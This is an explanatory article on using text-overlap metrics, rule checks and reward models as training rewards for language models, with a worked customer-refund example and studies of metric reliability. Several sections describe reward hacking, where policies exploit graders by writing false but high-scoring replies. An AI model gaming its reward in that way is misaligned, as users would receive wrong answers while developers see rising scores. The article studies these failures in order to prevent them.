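# Programmatic Graders as Training Rewards for Open-Ended Text: ROUGE, BLEU, Rule Checks and Rubrics against Human Judgement

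## How a grader's score trains a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. Often they then train it to reproduce reference answers, which are stored answers written by a person or another model. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a procedure called the grader turns each answer into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The model, as the source of these sampled answers, is called the policy.

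The grader can be any function from text to a number, and its scores need not be right. It can compare a sum with the known result, count how many words a summary shares with a reference summary (roughly what the metrics ROUGE and BLEU do), or return another language model's mark out of ten. Unlike a sum, a summary or a reply to a customer whose parcel is missing has many right answers, and for such texts the score can rise without the writing improving. Whether a higher score means a better answer then depends on the grader and on how strongly the training optimizes the score.

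### The training loop

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. At each iteration the algorithm draws a question, the model being trained writes several candidate answers, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then takes a gradient step, a small change to the model's parameters that makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less so. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). At that scale a grader has to use little compute per answer, which is a large part of the appeal of a formula.

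The training update receives the score as a single number, with no information about what was good or bad in the text. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, point out that text metrics usually provide no derivative for each token and can rate only a finished answer. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished answer, so a developer can use ROUGE as the reward without changing anything else.

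Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the grader's score. The first term is the policy's expected score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the policy from before this stage of training. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective for open-ended instructions, and *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same objective, except for $r$, for problems with checkable answers.

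The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the penalty measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average, over answers that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the frozen model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the frozen model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open family of models, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 in its single-task experiments. With those values, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start of training is between 0.02 and 0.23 ($\beta$ times the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3), very little compared with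 the reward of 10.

The penalty is meant to stop a policy from earning high scores with text nobody would want to read. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the grader. Without the penalty, the model easily reached high reward, but its text became less natural as measured by perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns the text a lower probability. However, the penalty is as large for a move towards better answers as for an equal move towards worse ones, so it limits the damage a bad grader can do mostly by limiting how much the policy learns from any grader. Some recent recipes, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit it.

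### Only differences within the group count

An algorithm still has to decide what counts as a high score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the score, and it reinforces answers that beat the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

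$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change the model's probabilities too far in a single update, and the KL penalty is applied separately from the advantage. When the grader scores only whole answers, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a support reply finds the right fix but quotes the wrong refund amount, the tokens in both parts receive the same advantage.

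Suppose four replies to a customer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.30 and their standard deviation about 0.094, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 0.4 to every score does not change the advantages, and neither does shrinking the gaps tenfold, so that the scores are 0.290, 0.295, 0.300 and 0.315.

A grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the group's average removes the excess. But the subtraction also removes the absolute level of quality, so the best of four useless replies is reinforced as strongly as the best of four excellent ones. Tiny gaps between scores, which may be noise, count as much as large ones. GRPO uses only the grader's ranking of answers to the same prompt. A grader can rank these no better than chance and still agree well with people across a whole dataset, simply because some prompts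 are easier than others.

If all the scores in a group are equal, the numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When nearly all the scores are equal, the few that differ get large advantages. With pass-or-fail rewards and 16 answers, for example, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas each correct answer in a group that is half right gets 1. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), however, credits the normalisation with keeping the training signal usable when rewards are rare.

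The training algorithm can add a bias unrelated to the grader. *OR Else* notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects the original objective's tendency to favour longer answers. When answers grow longer during a run, the cause may therefore be the grader or the update rule.

### Four sources of reward

*Programmatic verifiers* are pieces of code that check a stated property of an answer and return pass or fail. The property must be one that can be written as code. Some verifiers also need a stored result to compare with, but often this isn't necessary. One task in *RESYN* is to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers. The verifier searches the response for a number between two answer markers, computes the true minimum itself and compares the two. Such code most easily goes wrong when extracting the answer, because a correct number outside the markers fails. When *Tulu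 3* replaced a single rule for locating the final answer to mathematics problems with one that tries three ways, reported scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points for the same models and problems. A verifier can also accurately check a property that matters little.

*Text-overlap metrics* score an answer by the words or word sequences it shares with a reference answer, and they need nothing besides that reference. Ramamurthy and colleagues built ROUGE, BLEU and similar measures into their training library as ready-made rewards. These metrics can give a low score to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, and a high score to an incorrect answer that uses similar words. Any fault in the reference also affects the score.

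A *reward model* is a network that learns from preferences, usually people's choices between two answers, to output a quality score. Once trained, it needs no reference answer. For the helpfulness reward model used to train R1, DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 pairs of answers, with preferences supplied by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The team put each pair to DeepSeek-V3 four times with the order of the answers shuffled, kept only clear preferences, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of comparable length. They took these precautions because judges are known to favour answers for their position or length, and a reward model trained on such preferences learns to do the same. A reward model's scores also become less trustworthy as the policy's outputs become less like the text in the training pairs.

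A *model grader* is a language model prompted to score an answer. The developer may also give it a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the case at hand. A model grader requires no preference data and can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but it can also accept a confident falsehood or score the same answer differently when the prompt changes. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that any reward that comes from a model, rather than from fixed rules, becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI used the preference-based reward only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

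In practice, these sources mix. Before training, Jiang and colleagues have a language model read each reference answer once to pick out keywords and write small Python checks for things like length and formatting. During training, a program computes the score using only rules, although what it measures depends on the language model's earlier judgement.

### Two meanings of "verifiable"

People call a reward "verifiable" to mean either that anyone can recompute the score and get the same number, or that the score establishes that the answer is good. Much confusion about open-ended tasks comes from mixing up these two meanings.

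An exact-match check on 17 + 25 is verifiable in both senses, because anyone can rerun the comparison and an answer that matches 42 is correct. The check covers only the result, though, and the reward for R1-Zero placed no constraint on the reasoning that led to it. Suppose instead that a customer has paid twice and the reference reply is "We have refunded the duplicate charge." The reply "We have not refunded the duplicate charge" shares all six words with the reference, while "Your money for the second payment is on its way back" shares only "the". Anyone who reruns the count will get the same result, but it ranks the reply that contradicts the reference above the one that agrees with it.

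Definitions in the literature tend to guarantee only the first sense, reproducibility. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines the method by its use of "automatically checkable" signals in place of models of human preference. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes deterministic signals that a program can check, and it allows the reward to come from running code or evaluating a metric. ROUGE meets this definition, and so does a reward model with published weights if it is run deterministically. Reproducibility lets outsiders audit a score and keeps the target from shifting during a run, but it is easy to achieve and provides little evidence about the quality of the answer.

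### Where the term came from

*Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. Its recipe keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gives 10 points if the answer passes and none otherwise. Half of its 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with a known result, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as a required length or format. The two senses of "verifiable" therefore differed from the start, because a reply can meet a length limit and still be useless. Training raised the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics problems and from 81.1% to 82.4% on constrained instructions. Its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. *Tulu 3* also reports that policies which drifted further from the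 starting model typically had lower average scores, and it documents over-optimisation on the constraint prompts.

*DeepSeek-R1* made the approach famous two months later. R1-Zero learned only from rule-based rewards for correct results and the required layout, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

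The same rules helped much less with open-ended writing. The stage of R1's training that concentrated on reasoning raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday requests, from 50.1 to 55.8, but lowered its score on the similar Arena-Hard from 77.0 to 73.2. The large gains came with the final stage, which added reward models for general requests. The score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. These gains call for some caution because DeepSeek-AI used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the preference pairs for the helpfulness reward model, so R1 may have been trained and tested by the same standard. DeepSeek-AI also acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on those tasks remains an open problem.

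Open-ended tasks are hard to reward because no program recognises every successful answer. This is more precise than the usual explanation, that they lack a single right answer. He and colleagues train without trouble on Sudoku-like puzzles that can have several solutions, because a short program recognises every valid one. For open-ended text, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a request that a model should refuse. A good answer explains the risk, declines, cites the relevant rule and offers a safer alternative, and it can be worded in countless ways. Judging a customer support reply also depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the refund went through. Because developers have no code that recognises success, they score something that tends to accompany it.

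### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is the score that training optimises in place of the quality people want. Reward hacking occurs when that score rises while the intended quality stalls or falls.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

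$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the two rooms. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms, although it still ignores the kitchen. Leaving things out is safe, roughly, as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing included. An overlap score for support replies fails this condition badly because it measures wording and omits whether the reply is true.

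Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two is constant. Practically every grader for open-ended text is therefore hackable. The researchers say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It gives equal weight to a good policy that the proxy undervalues and a bad one that it overvalues, though training is far more likely to find the second. A grader can also be hackable without being hacked in a given training run.

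*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the strict notion for that reason and proposes a definition that first requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of the starting policy. Hacking then occurs when the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This fits the experience of people who train models on plausible metrics, because it allows for a proxy that is good at first but fails when optimized. However, the definition excludes training that merely fails to help. If a run raises the overlap score by half but the model solves no more customers' problems than before, it doesn't count as hacking, even though the developer gained nothing from the training.

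Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising. The turning point isn't visible in the proxy's curve, so finding it requires measuring quality another way. They therefore recommend that developers restrict the policies or the amount of optimisation, and validate the result before deploying it.

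## What ROUGE and BLEU can and cannot detect

Researchers built the overlap metrics ROUGE and BLEU to evaluate finished systems, not to train them. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to compare machine translation systems. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to compare automatic summaries with summaries written by people. Both names include "understudy" because the metrics stand in for human judges, who are slow and expensive.

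The source text determines most of the content of a translation or summary, so two good versions usually share names, figures and many ordinary words. A support reply has no such source text, so overlap with a reference is weaker evidence of quality.

### How ROUGE counts

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that a reply $y$ shares with a reference $y^*$:

$$m_n=\sum_{g}\min\big(c_y(g),\,c_{y^*}(g)\big)$$

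Here $c_y(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the reply, and $c_{y^*}(g)$ is the number of times it occurs in the reference. With $N_n(\cdot)$ for the total number of n-grams in a text, recall, precision and their harmonic mean, F1, are

$$R_n=\frac{m_n}{N_n(y^*)},\qquad P_n=\frac{m_n}{N_n(y)},\qquad F_n=\frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}=\frac{2m_n}{N_n(y)+N_n(y^*)}$$

Lin's original ROUGE-N measured only recall, which suits a contest where every summary has the same length limit. Without a limit, extra text can raise recall and never lowers it, so a policy trained on recall could raise its score just by writing more. The examples below use F1, which penalises words that match nothing.

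ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Other words may stand in between. If $|y|$ is the number of words in $y$,

$$F_L=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(y,y^*)}{|y|+|y^*|}$$

Only an exact copy of the reference scores 1 on this measure.

### How BLEU counts

BLEU first computes a precision for each $n$ from 1 to 4, which is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the output. It clips the matches, counting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "card" once, clipping lowers the word precision of the reply "card card card card" from 4/4 to 1/4.

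Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU adds a brevity penalty (BP). For an output of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

The exponential term is the geometric mean of the four precisions. With several references, BLEU counts matches for each n-gram up to its highest count in any one reference and sets $r$ to the reference length closest to the candidate's.

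BLEU's geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero, so an output with no matching four-word sequence scores 0. This rarely mattered in BLEU's original use. The original metric adds up matches and totals over a whole test set before dividing, according to *BLEU Score*, the documentation for BLEU in the widely used Python toolkit NLTK. NLTK scores a single sentence with the same calculation, treating it as a test set of one. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, so zeros become common. To avoid them, *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses BLEU as a reward for training language models, applies smoothing, a small correction that keeps the precision for longer n-grams above zero when nothing matches.

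### Four replies about a refund

In this constructed example, a company refunds a customer on a Monday morning and the money arrives on Friday. The 13-word reference reply is "The refund was issued today and will reach your card within five days." The policy writes four replies. The scores ignore capital letters and punctuation, and BLEU is unsmoothed.

| Reply | Text | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU |
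|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated copy (false) | The refund was not issued today and will not reach your card within five days | 0.929 | 0.769 | 0.577 |
| Paraphrase (true) | We sent the money back this morning; expect it on your card by Friday | 0.222 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Fragments | refund issued today card within five days | 0.700 | 0.444 | 0.216 |
| Deflection | Please contact support | 0 | 0 | 0 |

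The negated copy has 15 words and contains all 13 words of the reference in order, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 13 / (15 + 13) = 0.929. The two insertions break only two of the reference's 12 word pairs, "was issued" and "will reach", so ten pairs still match and ROUGE-2 is 2 × 10 / (14 + 12) = 0.769. For BLEU, the matches are 13 of 15 words, 10 of 14 pairs, 7 of 13 triples and 4 of 12 four-word sequences. The copy is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions. The product is 1/9, which gives a score of 0.577.

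The paraphrase has 14 words and shares only "the", "your" and "card" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 3 / (14 + 13) = 0.222. Its BLEU score is 0 because only one two-word sequence, "your card", matches and no three-word sequence does. All seven words of the fragments appear in the reference in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score is 2 × 7 / (7 + 13) = 0.700. The geometric mean of their BLEU precisions is 0.508, but the brevity penalty of 0.424 reduces their BLEU score to 0.216.

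With ROUGE-L as the reward, the four scores have a mean of 0.463 and a population standard deviation of 0.369, which gives GRPO advantages of +1.26 for the negated copy, +0.64 for the fragments, −0.65 for the paraphrase and −1.25 for the deflection. Training would most reinforce the negated copy, which is false, and would make the paraphrase, which is true, less likely. With BLEU, the advantages are +1.61 for the negated copy, +0.07 for the fragments and −0.84 for both the paraphrase and the deflection.

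Smoothing does not change the order. A common version adds one to the numerator and denominator of the fractions for pairs, triples and four-word sequences. This raises the paraphrase's score from 0 to 0.118, but the fragments then score 0.261 and the negated copy 0.611.

These replies were chosen to make the metrics fail, so they show that such a reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

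### What shared wording does reveal

The scores are still far from random. The deflection, which has nothing to do with the refund, gets zero from all three metrics. A response also earns credit for including an exact figure, name or date from the reference, and such details are often what matters in an answer. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One response had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion, as in the reference, and scored 0.18 on BLEU, compared with 0.10 for the competing response. It earned credit for n-grams that matched both the correct fact and the requested layout.

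Overlap scores are also hard to fool with text that has no relation to the reference. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* by replacing summaries of news articles with a sentence asserting that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. UniEval, a metric that uses a trained language model to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, gave this sentence 0.905 overall, compared with 0.864 for the real summaries. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 for the real summaries to 0.126 for the sentence. A policy trained on ROUGE can't earn a high score by praising its own answer, because it has to produce words from the reference.

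### Where the formulas go wrong

**Negation** lowers the scores only slightly because it changes few words. If a reply copies an $n$-word reference and inserts $k$ new words, its ROUGE-L score is $2n/(2n+k)$. For the refund reply this is 26/28. A copy of a 100-word reference with one added "not" scores 200/201, or 0.995, though that word may reverse its main point. BLEU falls further, because an inserted word can break up to three four-word sequences, but it is still about 0.975 in this example. Changing a figure has a similarly small effect. If the refund reply promises the money within fifty days instead of five, ROUGE-L is 0.923 and BLEU is 0.842.

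The metrics do lower the score for these errors, so an accurate copy of the reference would score higher than the negated one. The false reply outscores the true one in the example because the true reply loses far more points for its different wording.

**Paraphrase** lowers ROUGE and BLEU scores more than negation does because both metrics penalize changed words, whatever the change does to the meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". In the summary experiment, the ROUGE-L score of 0.286 was the average for summaries from the original dataset, scored against ten further human summaries of each article. Competent human writing therefore scored far below 1 even with ten references. Mathematical results can also take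 many equivalent forms, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this is why BLEU performs poorly in mathematics.

**Broken text** can score well if it contains the right words. The fragments in the example have no verb connecting them, yet their ROUGE-L score is more than three times that of the fluent paraphrase. Early summarisers trained on ROUGE drifted towards broken sentences. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ignores their order, so it would give the reference a perfect score even with its words in reverse order. ROUGE-L would give the reversed text 0.077.

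A metric cannot penalise scrambled words without also penalising some harmless rearrangements. "The refund will reach your card within five days and was issued today" has the same words and meaning as the reference, but its ROUGE-L score is 0.692, below both the negated copy and the fragments. ROUGE-2 gives it 0.750, also just below the negated copy, while BLEU scores it higher, at 0.636 against 0.577.

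**Length** affects the score even when every statement is correct. "The refund was issued today" is true, but it scores only 0.556 on ROUGE-L and 0.202 on BLEU, mostly because it is short. That may be reasonable, since the customer also wants to know when the money will arrive. But a reply that repeats the whole reference and adds 26 unmatched words on what to do if the money is late scores only 0.5 on ROUGE-L and about 0.31 on BLEU, although the addition makes it more useful. Both metrics favour replies about as long as the reference, whether or not that length suits the customer. Chang and colleagues also suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that the scores obscure the differences between good and bad answers.

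ROUGE does not always penalize a text for being cut short. In their stress tests, He and colleagues added one kind of error to human-written texts and counted a failure if a metric's average score did not fall. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed when the error was truncation. This can happen with an F1 score because removing words that match nothing shrinks the denominator without changing the numerator. ROUGE also failed a test with damaged punctuation, which many implementations discard before counting.

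**Errors in the reference** become part of the target. Suppose the agent who wrote the reference was mistaken and the refund never went out. The negated copy is then accurate and the paraphrase false, but every number in the table stays the same. If the agent wrote "five" where the company's policy is fifteen, a reply with the correct figure scores lower than one that repeats the error, so training teaches the model to make the agent's mistake.

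ROUGE and BLEU don't use **facts outside the text**. They are calculated from only the reply and the reference, without the customer's question. They therefore can't detect whether "by Friday" agrees with "within five days", which depends on the date of the ticket, or whether either is true, which depends on the payment system.

This matters most when the policy cannot look up the payment. Suppose that 70% of the references in a dataset are the original refund sentence and the other 30% are its negated version. A policy that always writes the original sentence scores 1 against the original and 0.929 against the negated version, for an average of 0.979, even though it is wrong about the refund 30% of the time. An honest reply that someone is checking the payment would score much lower every time, because it shares few words with either reference. If the policy can see the payment record, the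 difference between 1 and 0.929 could be enough to teach it to check the record, because GRPO magnifies small gaps within a group.

### More references

The obvious remedy for low scores on correct paraphrases is to store several correct answers. Suppose the company adds a second reference: "We have sent your money back and you should see it on your card by Friday." A ROUGE-L grader usually scores a reply against each reference and keeps the highest score. The paraphrase shares ten words, in order, with the new reference, so its score rises from 0.222 to 0.667.

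The negated copy still scores 0.929, because the procedure takes the maximum and an extra reference can therefore never lower a score. The new GRPO advantages are +1.02 for the negated copy, +0.36 for the fragments, +0.27 for the paraphrase and −1.66 for the deflection. Training would now encourage the paraphrase, which is true, but it would still encourage the false negated copy almost four times as strongly.

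BLEU behaves similarly, since further references can only add matches. The paraphrase's score rises from 0 to 0.426. The negated copy's score falls from 0.577 to 0.540 because of a small brevity penalty, not the negation. The copy has 15 words, and the reference closest to it in length is now the new 16-word one.

More references therefore help when a correct answer is worded differently, and they make the length of any one reference matter less. They do little to fix the problems with negation and fragments. Each added reference may also contain an error, and a reply that matches a single faulty reference gets full credit.

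### Stems and synonyms

Stemming reduces words to a common root before counting, so a reply's words can match the reference's even in a different grammatical form, as with "issued" and "issue" or "days" and "day". In the refund example, stemming changes none of the ROUGE scores, because the paraphrase uses different words and the negated copy already matches every word of the reference.

According to Zhang and colleagues, METEOR, another translation metric, first looks for exact matches and then accepts shared stems, synonyms from a lexicon and entries in a paraphrase table. Suppose a generous lexicon pairs "money" with "refund", "sent" with "issued" and "morning" with "today". The paraphrase then has six matching words instead of three, and counting these pairs as matches doubles its ROUGE-1 score from 0.222 to 0.444. That is still less than half the score of the negated copy. No lexicon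 can safely list "by Friday" as a synonym of "within five days", because the two phrases give the same deadline only on certain days of the week.

### Matching by meaning

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It uses BERT or a similar language model to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The same word can therefore have different embeddings in different sentences. BERTScore compares two tokens by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. It pairs each reference token with the most similar token in the reply to compute recall, and each reply token with the most similar token in the reference to compute precision:

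$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad P_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad F_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{2P_{\mathrm{BERT}}R_{\mathrm{BERT}}}{P_{\mathrm{BERT}}+R_{\mathrm{BERT}}}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are the embeddings of reference and reply tokens, scaled to length 1 so that their dot product is the cosine similarity. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, reports that BERTScore is the most common metric built on language models, used in 13 papers in its sample.

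Under this formula, the paraphrase should gain because "money" can earn credit without being identical to "refund", and "sent" can count as a near match for "issued". The negated copy should still score near the top. If identical words have a similarity of 1 and each "not" has a similarity of 0 to every word in the reference, recall is 1, precision is 13/15 and F1 is 0.929, exactly the ROUGE-L score. In practice, "not" will usually resemble some word in the reference at least slightly, which raises the score. The score can fall below 0.929 only if an added "not" shifts the embeddings of the words around it, such as "issued". We cannot tell from the formula alone whether that shift is large enough to put the paraphrase ahead.

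Tests suggest that negating a sentence often changes a metric's score too little. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several of these tests. One study compared 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences and found that metrics based on BERT, including BERTScore, rated the negated ones as highly similar. Two larger studies found that most metrics detect negations poorly and that their scores differ strongly from human ratings when negations occur.

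Two optional features of BERTScore do not help. One gives more weight to words that appear in fewer reference sentences. "Not" is common in support replies, so this weighting would make the added words count for even less. Because even unrelated sentences have fairly high similarities, the other feature subtracts a baseline $b$, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divides by $1-b$. Zhang and colleagues intend this rescaling only to make the scores easier to read, and it leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

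BERTScore may also fail to penalise fragments. All seven of their words appear in the reference, although the embeddings will differ somewhat because the surrounding words are different. In He and colleagues' stress tests, the precision and F1 versions of BERTScore failed to penalise truncated text, as did ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

Developers can also train a metric to detect negation. Anschütz and colleagues started from BLEURT, a BERT-based model trained on human ratings to score a text against a reference. They assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated (labelled 0) and half paraphrased (labelled 1), and trained a small version of BLEURT on most of these pairs together with human ratings of translations. On DEMETR, a benchmark of translations with deliberate errors, the resulting NegBLEURT had a sensitivity to negation of 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20. For completely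 unrelated translations, the sensitivity was 1.64 for NegBLEURT and 0.81 for BLEURT-20.

The improvement was narrow. For replaced numbers, NegBLEURT's sensitivity was 0.09, compared with 0.05 for BLEURT-20, so a refund "within fifty days" might still pass. For shuffled words, it was 0.05, far below BLEURT-20's 0.46. The small model NegBLEURT was built on already failed to detect swapped words, and training on negation did not fix this.

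Better training data might close such gaps one at a time, but it can't correct a wrong reference or show whether the refund went out. Like ROUGE, BERTScore and NegBLEURT take only the reply and the reference as inputs. A grader also needs the payment record to catch a false statement that agrees with a mistaken reference.

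## How often overlap scores agree with people

Researchers measure how often ROUGE and BLEU rank a worse answer above a better one by scoring existing texts and comparing the scores with people's ratings. They don't train a model on these scores, so their results describe the metrics before any policy has learned to score highly on them. The findings seem to conflict at first. ROUGE poorly predicts which news summaries people rate higher, but BLEU does almost as well as large reward models on answers to chatbot users.

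### Measuring agreement

Suppose that $N$ systems summarise the same $M$ articles. Write $x_i^j$ for the metric's score for system $i$'s summary of article $j$, and $z_i^j$ for the human rating. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes two correlations:

$$r_{\mathrm{sys}}=\mathrm{corr}_i\Big(\tfrac1M\sum_j x_i^j,\ \tfrac1M\sum_j z_i^j\Big),\qquad r_{\mathrm{sum}}=\frac1M\sum_j \mathrm{corr}_i\big(x_i^j,\,z_i^j\big)$$

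The system-level correlation, $r_{\mathrm{sys}}$, compares each system's average metric score over all the articles with its average score from people. It is high if the metric puts the systems in the same order as people do. The summary-level correlation, $r_{\mathrm{sum}}$, compares the metric's scores with people's scores for the summaries of one article at a time, then averages the results. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt in which the metric gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. Choosing at random would reach 50%.

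A metric can agree well with people when ranking systems but poorly when scoring single texts, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose that each system's quality is the same on every article, and that the metric adds an independent random error to each score. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality across systems, the correlation on single summaries is $1/\sqrt{1+9}$, or 0.32. Averaging over 100 articles divides the error's variance by 100, which raises the system-level correlation to $1/\sqrt{1+0.09}$, or 0.96.

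GRPO compares single answers, so the lower figure is the relevant one for training. A metric's errors often follow a pattern, such as low scores for paraphrases, and a policy can learn that pattern. Purely random errors would do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over many training steps.

Correlations can be roughly converted to pairwise agreement to compare studies. If scores and ratings are jointly normal with correlation $r$, they put a random pair of texts in the same order with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$. A correlation of 0.3 then corresponds to about 60% agreement, and 74% agreement requires a correlation of about 0.69.

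### Single summaries of news articles

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tested ROUGE on summarization, where developers were then using it as a reward. They used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Four of the five summaries came from different models, and the fifth was a human-written reference. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale.

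ROUGE-1 had a Spearman correlation (which uses only ranks) of 0.290 with the average human ratings and a Pearson correlation (which uses the values) of 0.304. The other overlap metrics had similar Spearman correlations, with ROUGE-L at 0.274, BLEU at 0.311 and METEOR at 0.305. Comparing BERT embeddings of the summary and the reference gave 0.312, so matching by meaning was hardly better than matching words on these texts.

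Böhm and colleagues also checked how well the metrics identify the best summaries, which matters most for a reward. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE-1, 39% met this standard, and they included 43% of all the good summaries. Barring ties, at most two summaries in five can qualify, so picking at random would be right up to 40% of the time.

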